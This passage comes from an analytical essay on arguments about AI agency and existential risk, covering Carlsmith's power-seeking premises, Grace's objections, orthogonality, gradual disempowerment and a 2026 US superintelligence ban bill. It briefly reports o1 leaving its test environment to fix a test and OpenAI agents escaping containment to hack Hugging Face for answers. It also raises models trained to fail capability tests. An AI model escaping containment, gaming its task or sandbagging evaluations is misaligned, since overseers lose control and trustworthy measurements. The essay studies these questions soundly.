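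The agreement sometimes has to include a lottery. If they start with anchovy three times out of four, giving up both vetoes lowers David's expected utility from 2.5 to 2.25. But if David gives up his veto only a third of the time, his expected utility rises to 2.75 and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker concedes that a system that can't be pumped for money has a utility function only if it also never passes up free money. Without an agreement, David and John can't be pumped for money, but they sometimes pass up free money.

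Wentworth now concludes that groups have an incentive to make contracts until they act like a single utility maximiser. The members must agree on how to share the gains, and this may fail if they expect different offers. The argument also assumes that they judge each swap only against what they have now, whereas under Thornley's policy they would take account of earlier offers. Most economists deny that a single utility maximiser can represent most real markets. Wentworth replies that someone could then make money by arranging the missing contracts, but arranging them may be expensive with millions of traders.

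Even a complete set of contracts wouldn't make the market an agent in the full sense. David and John would accept and refuse offers consistently, but the contracts wouldn't make them go looking for a sausage pizza.

### Tools that advise and agents that act

A different argument for agency is based on performance. Holden Karnofsky, then a charity evaluator, had proposed that advanced AI could be a *tool*. A tool calculates which action would best serve some purpose and shows the user the result, as Google Maps does with a route. An agent also carries out the action.

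Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools will lose to agents for two reasons. One is that a person slows the process down:

greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ the share of the time the person takes

If a person accounts for half the time it takes to make a trade, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. As the AI gets faster, the person's share of the time grows, and so does the speedup from removing them.

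Gwern also argues that agents learn better, because they can choose their own data. Suppose a system has to find the lowest of 1,024 temperature settings at which a material melts. If it chooses each test, it can start in the middle and halve the range every time, which takes 10 tests. With randomly chosen settings, it would typically need hundreds. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself, which produced positions that weren't in the human games.

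Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can behave like a tool by only answering questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It also compares the best possible systems, and developers may find it easier to train a good tool than a good agent.

Gwern uses "agent" very broadly in this essay. The examples of helpful actions include a network choosing which parts of an input to focus on and a program choosing which pictures to learn from. A system can do these things without pursuing any goal outside its own computation. The melting-point search needs only a simple rule, and a laboratory assistant could run the tests. Base language models also gained a wide range of abilities by predicting text that people had chosen. The learning argument is good evidence that choosing data is useful, but weaker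 evidence that capable systems need goals in the world.

The commercial argument is better support for the claim that agents are likely. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that companies are trying to make their AIs agentic because users want it. It also argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave like agents, whether or not the developers intend it. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. o1 showed initiative, but the testers had given it a task and the means to act, so the example isn't evidence that a system without those would become an agent.

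A tool could also advise its user to let it act as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of a user who asks an AI for the best plan using the resources they control. The AI is one of those resources, and perhaps the most effective, so the best plan may be to let it act. The user could refuse, though Gwern expects people to check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it.

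### What the world-model theorem proves

An agent that pursues goals over many steps seems to need an accurate picture of what its actions do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a version of this. A *world model*, in their sense, gives the approximate probability that each action in each state of the environment leads to each possible next state. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

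- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its rules never change, and an agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state and does not choose its actions at random.
- Someone gives the agent a goal, which can be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

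If P is the true probability of some result, one can recover an estimate of it from the agent's choices alone, and:

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to offer the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens 70% of the time. Before ten pushes, the robot presses one of two buttons. If it presses blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times. If it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens r times or fewer. When r is 6, a perfect robot presses blue, which succeeds 65% of the time. When r is 7, it presses red, which succeeds 62% of the time. The change from blue to red shows that seven openings is the median result, so the door opens about 70% of the time. An observer can learn this from the robot's choices, without looking inside the robot or watching the door.

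If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 when n is 11 and 0.07 when n is 101. If the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error is still at most 0.22 when n is 101. A long planning horizon can therefore reveal a good model even if the agent usually fails.

Richens and colleagues also tested the idea in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents broke the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and this error fell as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

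*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions by extending the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose at random. For random choices, the proof requires δ to be below a half, and the guarantee is weaker. The paper also shows that the agent needs to handle only a much smaller set of goals, each with two alternatives.

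In the theorem, the experimenter supplies every goal, and the agent has to pursue whichever one it gets. The proof does not imply that the agent has a goal of its own, or that it would keep pursuing an old goal after the experimenter assigned a new one. Richens and colleagues also say they have not shown that the agent uses its world model to plan, only that its behaviour contains the information in that model.

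The proof shows that agents of this kind must contain a world model, but it doesn't show that a system with a world model must be an agent. The requirement also doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step, because Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

If a firm met the conditions, its choices would contain a world model even if no employee knew all of it. The theorem doesn't apply to natural selection, because nobody can give it a goal and observe its choices.

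The result does make agency look easy to add, because a planning program with an accurate world model and a well-defined goal can in principle work out what to do. Whether a system with such a model becomes an agent may then depend mostly on what people connect to it.

### Broad capability without a single agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that we should picture advanced AI as a flexible collection of services that could together provide general intelligence, rather than as one mind with a utility function. For example, one service could propose designs for a bridge, another could test them in simulation and a third could estimate the costs, while engineers decide what to build. New services would come from research and development, much of which AI could automate. Agents would be one of many kinds of product to come from this work.

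This picture shows that broad capability need not belong to one agent. Drexler's later *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* applies it to large language models and emphasises how people combine AI systems. But a combination of systems can also be an agent. If one service sets subgoals, another carries them out and a third revises the plan when something goes wrong, the whole system may pursue a goal even though none of its parts does. People who want an AI to earn money for them with little supervision have a reason to build such a system.

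Individual systems can also get things done without searching for new ways to do them. Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It reliably tidies the house, but it won't invent a new method or try to make itself more consistent. For the same reason, it would do worse in an unfamiliar house, so the example better supports the claim that a system can be capable without much agency than the claim that it can be *generally* capable without much agency.

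Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, aim directly for general capability. They treat agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, the means of acting on the world. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would keep intelligence but leave out goal-directedness and affordances. Its world model would generate causal theories, and its inference machine would use them to answer questions.

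One proposed use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail around AI agents. Before an agent changed a hospital's software, for example, the Scientist AI could estimate the probability that the change would harm a patient, and a separate rule could block the change if that probability exceeded a set threshold. The Scientist AI would affect what happens without choosing a goal, although the people who set the threshold would have a goal in mind.

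The Scientist AI proposal separates properties that arguments about AI often combine. It gives a reason to doubt that agency is necessary, but doesn't show that a Scientist AI would be as capable as an agent. Gwern's argument about data applies, because a system that can't run experiments has to learn from whatever data other people collect. Scientists could run the experiments it predicts would be most informative, but this would take time, and its questions would start to influence the world. Bengio and colleagues don't assume that leaving agency out of the design is enough, since they also plan safeguards against it emerging unexpectedly.

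### People with AI of the same generation

An AI agent outperforming a person doesn't show that the performance requires an agent. Grace argues that the right comparison is with people who have the best AI tools available at the time. An AI agent that makes pictures would be far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with an image generator in late 2022. She claims only that the gap may be smaller than it looks, not that people with tools would win. A smaller gap would put less pressure on people to hand over control and give them more time to respond.

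Grace concedes that an agent might have three advantages over a tool. First, there may be no equally capable tool, if training a system to that level always produces an agent. Second, an agent can take the final goal into account at every step, whereas a tool that handles one part of a job works without information about what the rest is for. Third, using one's own ability is smoother than using a tool. For example, someone who is good at mental arithmetic will do calculations more often than someone who has to get out a calculator.

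The last advantage should matter most for short, fast tasks. Suppose a person needs 10 minutes to give an AI its instructions and check the result. If the AI's work takes one minute, the person with the tool needs 11 minutes and the agent needs one. The extra 10 minutes hardly matter on a 100-hour job, but longer work usually takes longer to check. If checking takes half as long as the AI's own work, the person with the tool needs at least one and a half times as long as the agent.

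People can also make the result worse. Gwern describes the history of "advanced chess", in which each player is a person with a chess program. As programs improved, the person stayed useful for a while and then became a handicap. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't even grandmasters did well by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people contributed mainly by preparing openings.

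Recent forecasting results fit Grace's point about the comparison. The AI systems that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench in 2026 were compared with forecasts made in July 2024, so the superforecasters could not have used those systems. A superforecaster who saw the best system's forecasts today could match it by copying them, and beat it by correcting its mistakes. Improving on the system's forecasts may be hard, since the benchmark's baseline models were shown market prices and still did worse than those prices.

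People remain important for less well-defined work. When Epoch AI tried leading models on its own tasks, none worked to the standard of an employee, but staff who use those models can correct or discard bad work.

None of these results compares people alone, people with AI and an autonomous agent of the same generation on the same job. Researchers could make this comparison by giving the same software specification, budget and deadline to programmers without AI, programmers who approve each step of a model's work, and that model working alone. If the model did best alone, agency would be useful for that job, and companies would be more likely to choose agents for similar ones. But if the programmers who approved each step also delivered a working program, the job could not have required an autonomous agent.

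## Which arguments about powerful AI depend on vague terms?

According to a common argument, companies will build AI agents more capable than people, some of those agents will have goals that conflict with ours, and they will be powerful enough to get their way. Critics reply that "capable", "agent" and "powerful" are too vague to support such a conclusion. How serious this objection is depends on what is wrong with each word.

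One possible fault in a term is the lack of a *sharp boundary*. Grace imagines a series of thermostats. The first switches the heating on and off, a later one also controls the windows, and the last upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. The thermostats don't clearly become goal-directed at any one point in the series, but we can still draw conclusions about the last one. A blurred boundary causes trouble mainly for systems near the middle.

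A word can also cover *many dimensions with no agreed weighting*, as "capable" does. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) points out that houses also differ in many ways, yet a mansion can be a better place to live than a shack. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) counts an agent's intelligence as higher only if it has improved on at least one dimension and got worse on none. This test gives the same answer under any weighting, but it can't rank an AI agent that is better at writing software against a firm that is better at building hospitals.

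*Equivocation* means using one word in two senses within an argument. Suppose someone argues that a prediction market is more capable than any of its traders, that the more capable side usually wins a conflict, and that the market would therefore usually win a conflict with a trader. "Capable" means "accurate" in the first claim and "able to get its way" in the second, so the conclusion wouldn't follow even if both claims were true. By contrast, a term with a blurred boundary or missing weights only makes a conclusion less certain.

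### Six premises

Carlsmith's version of the argument is unusually easy to check because he numbers the premises and defines the main terms. It concerns AI systems with three properties:

- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring considerable power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
- *Agentic planning*: it makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. AlphaGo qualifies, but a thermostat does not.
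- *Strategic awareness*: its model of the world is good enough to show what would happen if it gained power over people and its surroundings. AlphaGo lacks this because it models only the Go board.

The argument is that, by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
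4. Some of those in use will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise's probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so the probability of the conclusion is the product of all six. In 2021, Carlsmith estimated about 65% for the first premise and about 5% for the conclusion, which implies about an 8% chance that the other five are all true if the first is. In May 2022, he raised his estimate for the conclusion to more than 10%.

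Carlsmith's argument depends very little on the word "intelligence" and doesn't require a system to be superintelligent or to maximise a utility function. He admits that his standard for advanced capability is imprecise, and he says confusion about planning and related ideas is one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

The table restates his premises in a way that keeps capability and power apart.

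| | Premise in more exact terms | What it needs beyond the earlier premises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some AI agent can do certain power-giving tasks more reliably than the best humans | A list of tasks and a budget |
| 2 | Developers expect such agents to be worth more to them than tools that only advise | Evidence of how much agency improves results |
| 3 | Training often produces objectives that unintended power would serve, and developers can't easily prevent this | Evidence about training methods |
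| 4 | From their actual positions, some agents gain enough power to do $1 trillion of damage | Evidence about their money and access |
| 5 | Together, they gain more power than the people trying to stop them, and keep it | Evidence about their numbers, their cooperation and human defences |
| 6 | A future in which people have lost control this way has lost most of its value | A judgement about what is valuable |

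No premise follows from the earlier ones by definition, so Carlsmith gives each a probability. The power-seeking theorems don't establish premise 3 either, because they are based on counts of possible reward functions, not on the ones that training produces.

Shorter versions of the argument can make these gaps harder to see. If "more capable" already means "more powerful", premises 4 and 5 seem to follow from premise 1. People sometimes argue this way by pointing out that humans control the fate of chimpanzees. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive, since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

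Even the careful version leaves room for a mistake, because "some set of tasks" is a low standard. A system might meet it by being the world's best hacker and poor at everything else, so the later premises must also apply to systems that limited. Carlsmith chose a low standard deliberately because he wanted a condition that all dangerous systems would meet, even if some harmless ones met it too. He doubts that any threshold separates the two exactly.

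Suppose there is a 90% chance that systems meeting a low standard become possible, and a 5% chance that the other five premises then hold. The combined probability is 4.5%. With a higher standard, the figures might be 40% and 10%, which gives 4%. Someone who equivocates, using the low standard for premise 1 and the higher one for the rest, would multiply 90% by 10% and get 9%. That is about twice what either standard supports, even though each number is reasonable for one of them.

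### Missing quantities

Grace argues in several objections that the case for AI risk depends on quantities nobody has measured. User demand and the pressure described by coherence arguments may both push AI systems towards having goals, and some degree of goal-directedness would be enough for disaster. But if we don't know how strong the push is or what degree would be enough, we can't conclude that systems will reach it.

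Users may also want a different kind of goal-directedness from the kind the argument requires. They want a system that gets a job done, whereas the argument requires one that takes every worthwhile opportunity to control more of the world. If systems that seek control in this way tend to cause harm, buyers have a reason to avoid them. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who find unforeseen ways to advance the company.

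A defender can reply that the bar may be low. Carlsmith's agentic planning requires only the kind of thinking people use to plan a trip, and people who think this way have seized whole countries. A few dangerous systems might also be enough, whatever most buyers prefer. But a low bar makes premise 3 less certain, because most people who plan trips never try to seize anything. Grace gives the example of her own wish for romance, which control of the universe might help with, but gaining that control would be so difficult and take so many resources that it isn't worth considering. Taking over would presumably be easier for an advanced AI, but it would have to be easy enough to be the best plan available.

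#### One mind and a society

Grace also objects to comparing an AI with one person and concluding that the AI could defeat everyone. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge other people accumulated and from institutions that help strangers cooperate.

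We shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than a person to invent better weapons than a whole society can. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them.

The best reply is that developers can run many copies of an AI, so it need not be one mind. Suppose a project needs 300,000 years of one person's work, and a million copies each work ten times as fast as a person. They could finish in 11 days if the work consisted only of thinking and could be divided perfectly among them. Real weapons also require factories and materials, so the project would take much longer. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating, which could put them in a stronger position than the simple comparison suggests.

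She gives a second exception. If the best mathematicians can solve only problems up to level 9, the rest of society can't solve a level 10 problem either, so an AI slightly better than the best mathematician would surpass everyone at once. This exception applies only to tasks where a group does little better than its best member, which rules out tasks like building a bomb.

"The AI is more capable than humans" could therefore mean that one copy beats one person, that all the copies beat one person, or that all the copies beat everyone. Only the last comes close to what premise 5 requires. Grace recommends asking how much thinking the AI systems do in total, and how much of it goes towards taking power. They probably can't take over if their combined thinking is slightly more than one von Neumann's, but they probably can if it matches that of a million modern civilisations.

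#### Intelligence and its rivals

Intelligence is only one source of power. Grace lists others, such as money, social standing, allies and a reputation for being trustworthy, and says she knows of no reason why an advantage in intelligence should eventually outweigh disadvantages in all of these. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but don't control them. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, a useful advantage that doesn't put them in charge of others.

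Grace uses chess to answer the objection that humans are too alike for such evidence to show what a much greater difference would do. The gap between the best and worst human players is about 2,000 points on the standard rating scale, and rough estimates put the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random at 400 to 2,800 points. This shows a wide human range in one skill, but not how much power would go to a system that was far better than every human at many skills.

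Carlsmith's definition supports a stronger reply. If a system is better than the best humans at business strategy and persuasion, it should be good at getting money and allies, so whether it has them depends partly on its capability. This reply works only if the AI has those skills, which high scores in mathematics wouldn't establish. Even then, laws could stop a persuasive system from owning property.

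#### The same argument about corporations

Grace then replaces "AI systems" with "corporations" throughout the argument. Corporations pursue goals, it is hard to give them exactly the right ones, and they can do far more than any individual. By the same reasoning, corporations would have taken control of the future from humanity. They cause real problems, but few people consider them an existential threat.

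Unlike an advanced AI, corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders. Corporations may also be less intelligent or less consistent than an advanced AI would be. Grace accepts that these differences may explain why corporations haven't destroyed the world, but says the original argument then has to mention them.

Carlsmith treats corporations as human agents and notes that human abilities and values limit them in ways that wouldn't apply to a fully non-human corporation. But his three properties (advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness) don't distinguish between the two. A large aircraft maker meets all his conditions except being an AI, because it designs better aircraft than the best individual engineer could, it makes plans, and its managers understand what they would gain from a larger market share or a senator's support.

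Grace's comparison therefore shows that the argument depends on an unstated premise, that AI agents will escape the limits that hold corporations back. This is plausible for copies of a model that need no salary and can't resign, but less so for a model that depends on a company for its computers and on customers for its income. Researchers can investigate this premise without agreeing on whether Boeing counts as superintelligent.

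Grace considers "control", "power" and "alignment with human values" vague, but guesses that people could clarify them without endangering the case for concern about AI. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see how anyone could find catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a more serious charge. They reconstruct the usual argument with two premises:

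1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The second premise is Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*. From the two premises, people conclude that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Müller and Cannon think each premise is true on a charitable reading, but that these readings use different senses of "intelligence". The first premise is about *general intelligence*, the whole range of human mental abilities at a much higher level. The second is about *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good means to a given goal.

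They try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, because humans can reflect on their goals and change them for ethical reasons, and a mind that far exceeds ours should be able to do the same. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. AlphaGo is superhuman at finding means to a goal, but it poses no threat because it evaluates only moves within the game.

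To become dangerous, a Go program would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that a program that can look beyond the board in this way could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. They also say that they could well be wrong, and that the risk deserves investigation because so much is at stake.

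Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He distinguishes between the ability to consider a thought and the ability to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go program could consider whether killing everyone would be bad, but if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", it would conclude that killing everyone is not bad in itself.

The same reasoning explains why reflecting on a goal might not change it. Suppose an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible asks whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to, so it will usually keep its goal. It would have reason to switch if a stronger AI threatened to destroy its paperclips unless it did, and promised to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ of them if it did.

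This answers the charge of equivocation. Both premises can be about the ability to achieve goals across many tasks, including strategy and persuasion, and the argument doesn't require a system unable to think about ethics. The remaining dispute is whether understanding an ethical truth would motivate an AI to act on it. People can understand a religion's rules without following them, but some philosophers hold that anyone who truly understands a moral duty has some motive to fulfil it. Häggström leaves this partly unsettled because the answer depends on whether there are objective moral truths.

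Using a single definition of intelligence doesn't fix the argument's other weak points. The first premise moves from intelligence to being beyond human control, which again requires evidence about power. The second premise is only that any combination of intelligence and goals is possible. Someone could shuffle a pack of cards into perfect order, but that doesn't make it likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers switch between this claim and a stronger one, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. Carlsmith's argument avoids this problem because his third premise compares how hard it is to build safe and unsafe systems.

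### Losing control without a powerful agent

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI tries to take it. Companies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems can do the work more cheaply, each organisation has a reason to replace people, and organisations that refuse may fall behind their competitors. Organisations that no longer need people have less reason to serve them. These changes can also reinforce each other, for example if companies with few workers use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them.

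This argument doesn't require an AI agent that outperforms the best humans, or depend on exactly where agency begins. Grace's comparison with corporations doesn't undermine it either, because corporations and markets are part of how people would lose control.

Parts of the process are also measurable, for example with Dahl's formula for power. If a law has a 70% chance of passing when most voters want it and a 10% chance when they don't, the voters' influence is the difference, 0.6. If the figures later become 35% and 25%, their influence has fallen to 0.1. Economists can track the share of national income that goes to wages.

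The outcome is harder to define. No obvious point marks where less influence becomes disempowerment, and there is no agreed way to combine influence over laws, wages and culture. Different kinds of influence can also move in opposite directions. Cheap AI services might give people better medicine and more choice about how to spend their time, while their votes count for less. The word "humanity" is ambiguous too. If ten people owned every AI company and fully controlled what the systems did, humans would still be in charge, although nearly everyone would have lost power.

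People can lose work without losing influence. Retired people do little paid work, but governments pay attention to them because they vote and have savings. Kulveit and colleagues' argument needs evidence that votes and savings would stop protecting people if nearly everyone did little paid work. The argument is clearer than Carlsmith's about how power would change hands, but it is vaguer about when people would have lost it, whereas a takeover by hostile AI agents would be unmistakable.

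### The cost of vagueness in law

A vague term in a criminal law can leave people unsure whether their work could send them to prison. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, raises this problem. The bill, which remains in committee, would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that some people who recklessly violated it could face up to 20 years in prison.

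The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described superintelligence in different ways. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* includes only systems that exceed human performance across *most* domains. Suppose there are 100 domains, and a system equals people in 40, beats them in 20 and does worse in the rest. The summary would probably cover it, but the press release would not.

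Neither description specifies whether "human" means an average person, the best expert or a team. The phrase about easy modification also leaves unclear what counts as part of the system. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the software around a model raised its score considerably, so a model might fall under the ban only after someone writes better software to run it in.

Both descriptions also cover any system capable enough to disempower humanity. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* criticises outcome-based definitions in general, because a regulator must act before the harm happens. It recommends banning specific warning signs with clear thresholds, as nuclear treaties do, and holding developers responsible for crossing them regardless of intent.

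#### Precursor traits

The Act does list six warning signs, which it calls "precursors". *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, explains that a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The Act would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one precursor. The first on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers.

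Reason argues that this would outlaw systems that leading companies already have. In their own press release, the sponsors say that AI models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders also cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face, looking for answers to their assignment.

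The bill's sponsors want an immediate halt to some current capabilities, including AI that develops new AI in place of people, so covering existing systems isn't necessarily a mistake. A law can also be very broad without being vague. The objection is strongest against anyone who presents the bill as a ban on only a future technology.

But some of the bill's wording is vague as well as broad. A program that runs experiments overnight automates part of AI research, and so does one that checks a researcher's code. The bill sets no threshold for "greatly". METR estimated that Anthropic's models were recently improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI's use in research, and a court would have to decide whether that counts as "greatly". Casar has said the bill targets *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, according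 to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, but Reason found that the term appears only once in the bill, without a definition.

The pause has a much more precise limit. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that it would apply to systems whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies can tell whether their systems exceed that limit, although, as with the EU's identical threshold, models at the limit will become more capable as training methods improve. The limit is easier to enforce than the traits, though the traits are closer to what the sponsors fear.

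A law could use both. The number could determine which models need testing, and criminal penalties could apply only to models that pass stated tests, such as completing 80% of a list of AI research projects within a fixed budget and without human help. Developers might train a model to fail the tests or stop just below 80%, so the department would have to keep revising them, but an engineer would at least know what the law prohibited.

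The word "superintelligence" has become harder to use. Common Dreams reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence, and that he had ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" sounds fake. Casar then criticised him for wanting to encourage a technology that could kill countless people. Trump and Casar probably meant different things by the word. If official documents adopt Trump's usage, "super intelligence" will cover all AI, including spam filters.

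### Arguments for safety

Reassuring arguments depend on the same vague terms. One is that corporations are already superintelligent and we have survived them, so we would survive superintelligent AI. This uses "superintelligent" in two senses, because corporations are superintelligent only in a much weaker sense than the AI that worries people would be. Another is that AI is only a tool, but the same model can be a tool in one product and part of an agent in another.

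Because capability is different from power, a model with high test scores may be unable to take over, and a model that now lacks money and legal rights may still be able to do harm.

Vague terms also make the probability of catastrophe hard to estimate. Suppose someone who has read all the arguments can say only that each of Carlsmith's six premises has a probability between 50% and 90%, given the earlier ones. The probability of catastrophe could then be anywhere from 1.6% to 53%, so that person has no basis for calling it either likely or negligible. More exact definitions could narrow the range, but they might move the estimate up or down.

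The effect is more one-sided when people apply Carlsmith's conditions to a particular system. He chose conditions that dangerous systems would have to meet, so if a system clearly lacks one, that is a good reason not to expect it to seek power in the way he describes. Meeting all three is much weaker evidence of danger, since harmless systems can meet them too. Even a system with no strategic awareness could replace millions of workers, so showing that a system lacks one of the conditions would do little to reassure someone worried about gradual disempowerment.
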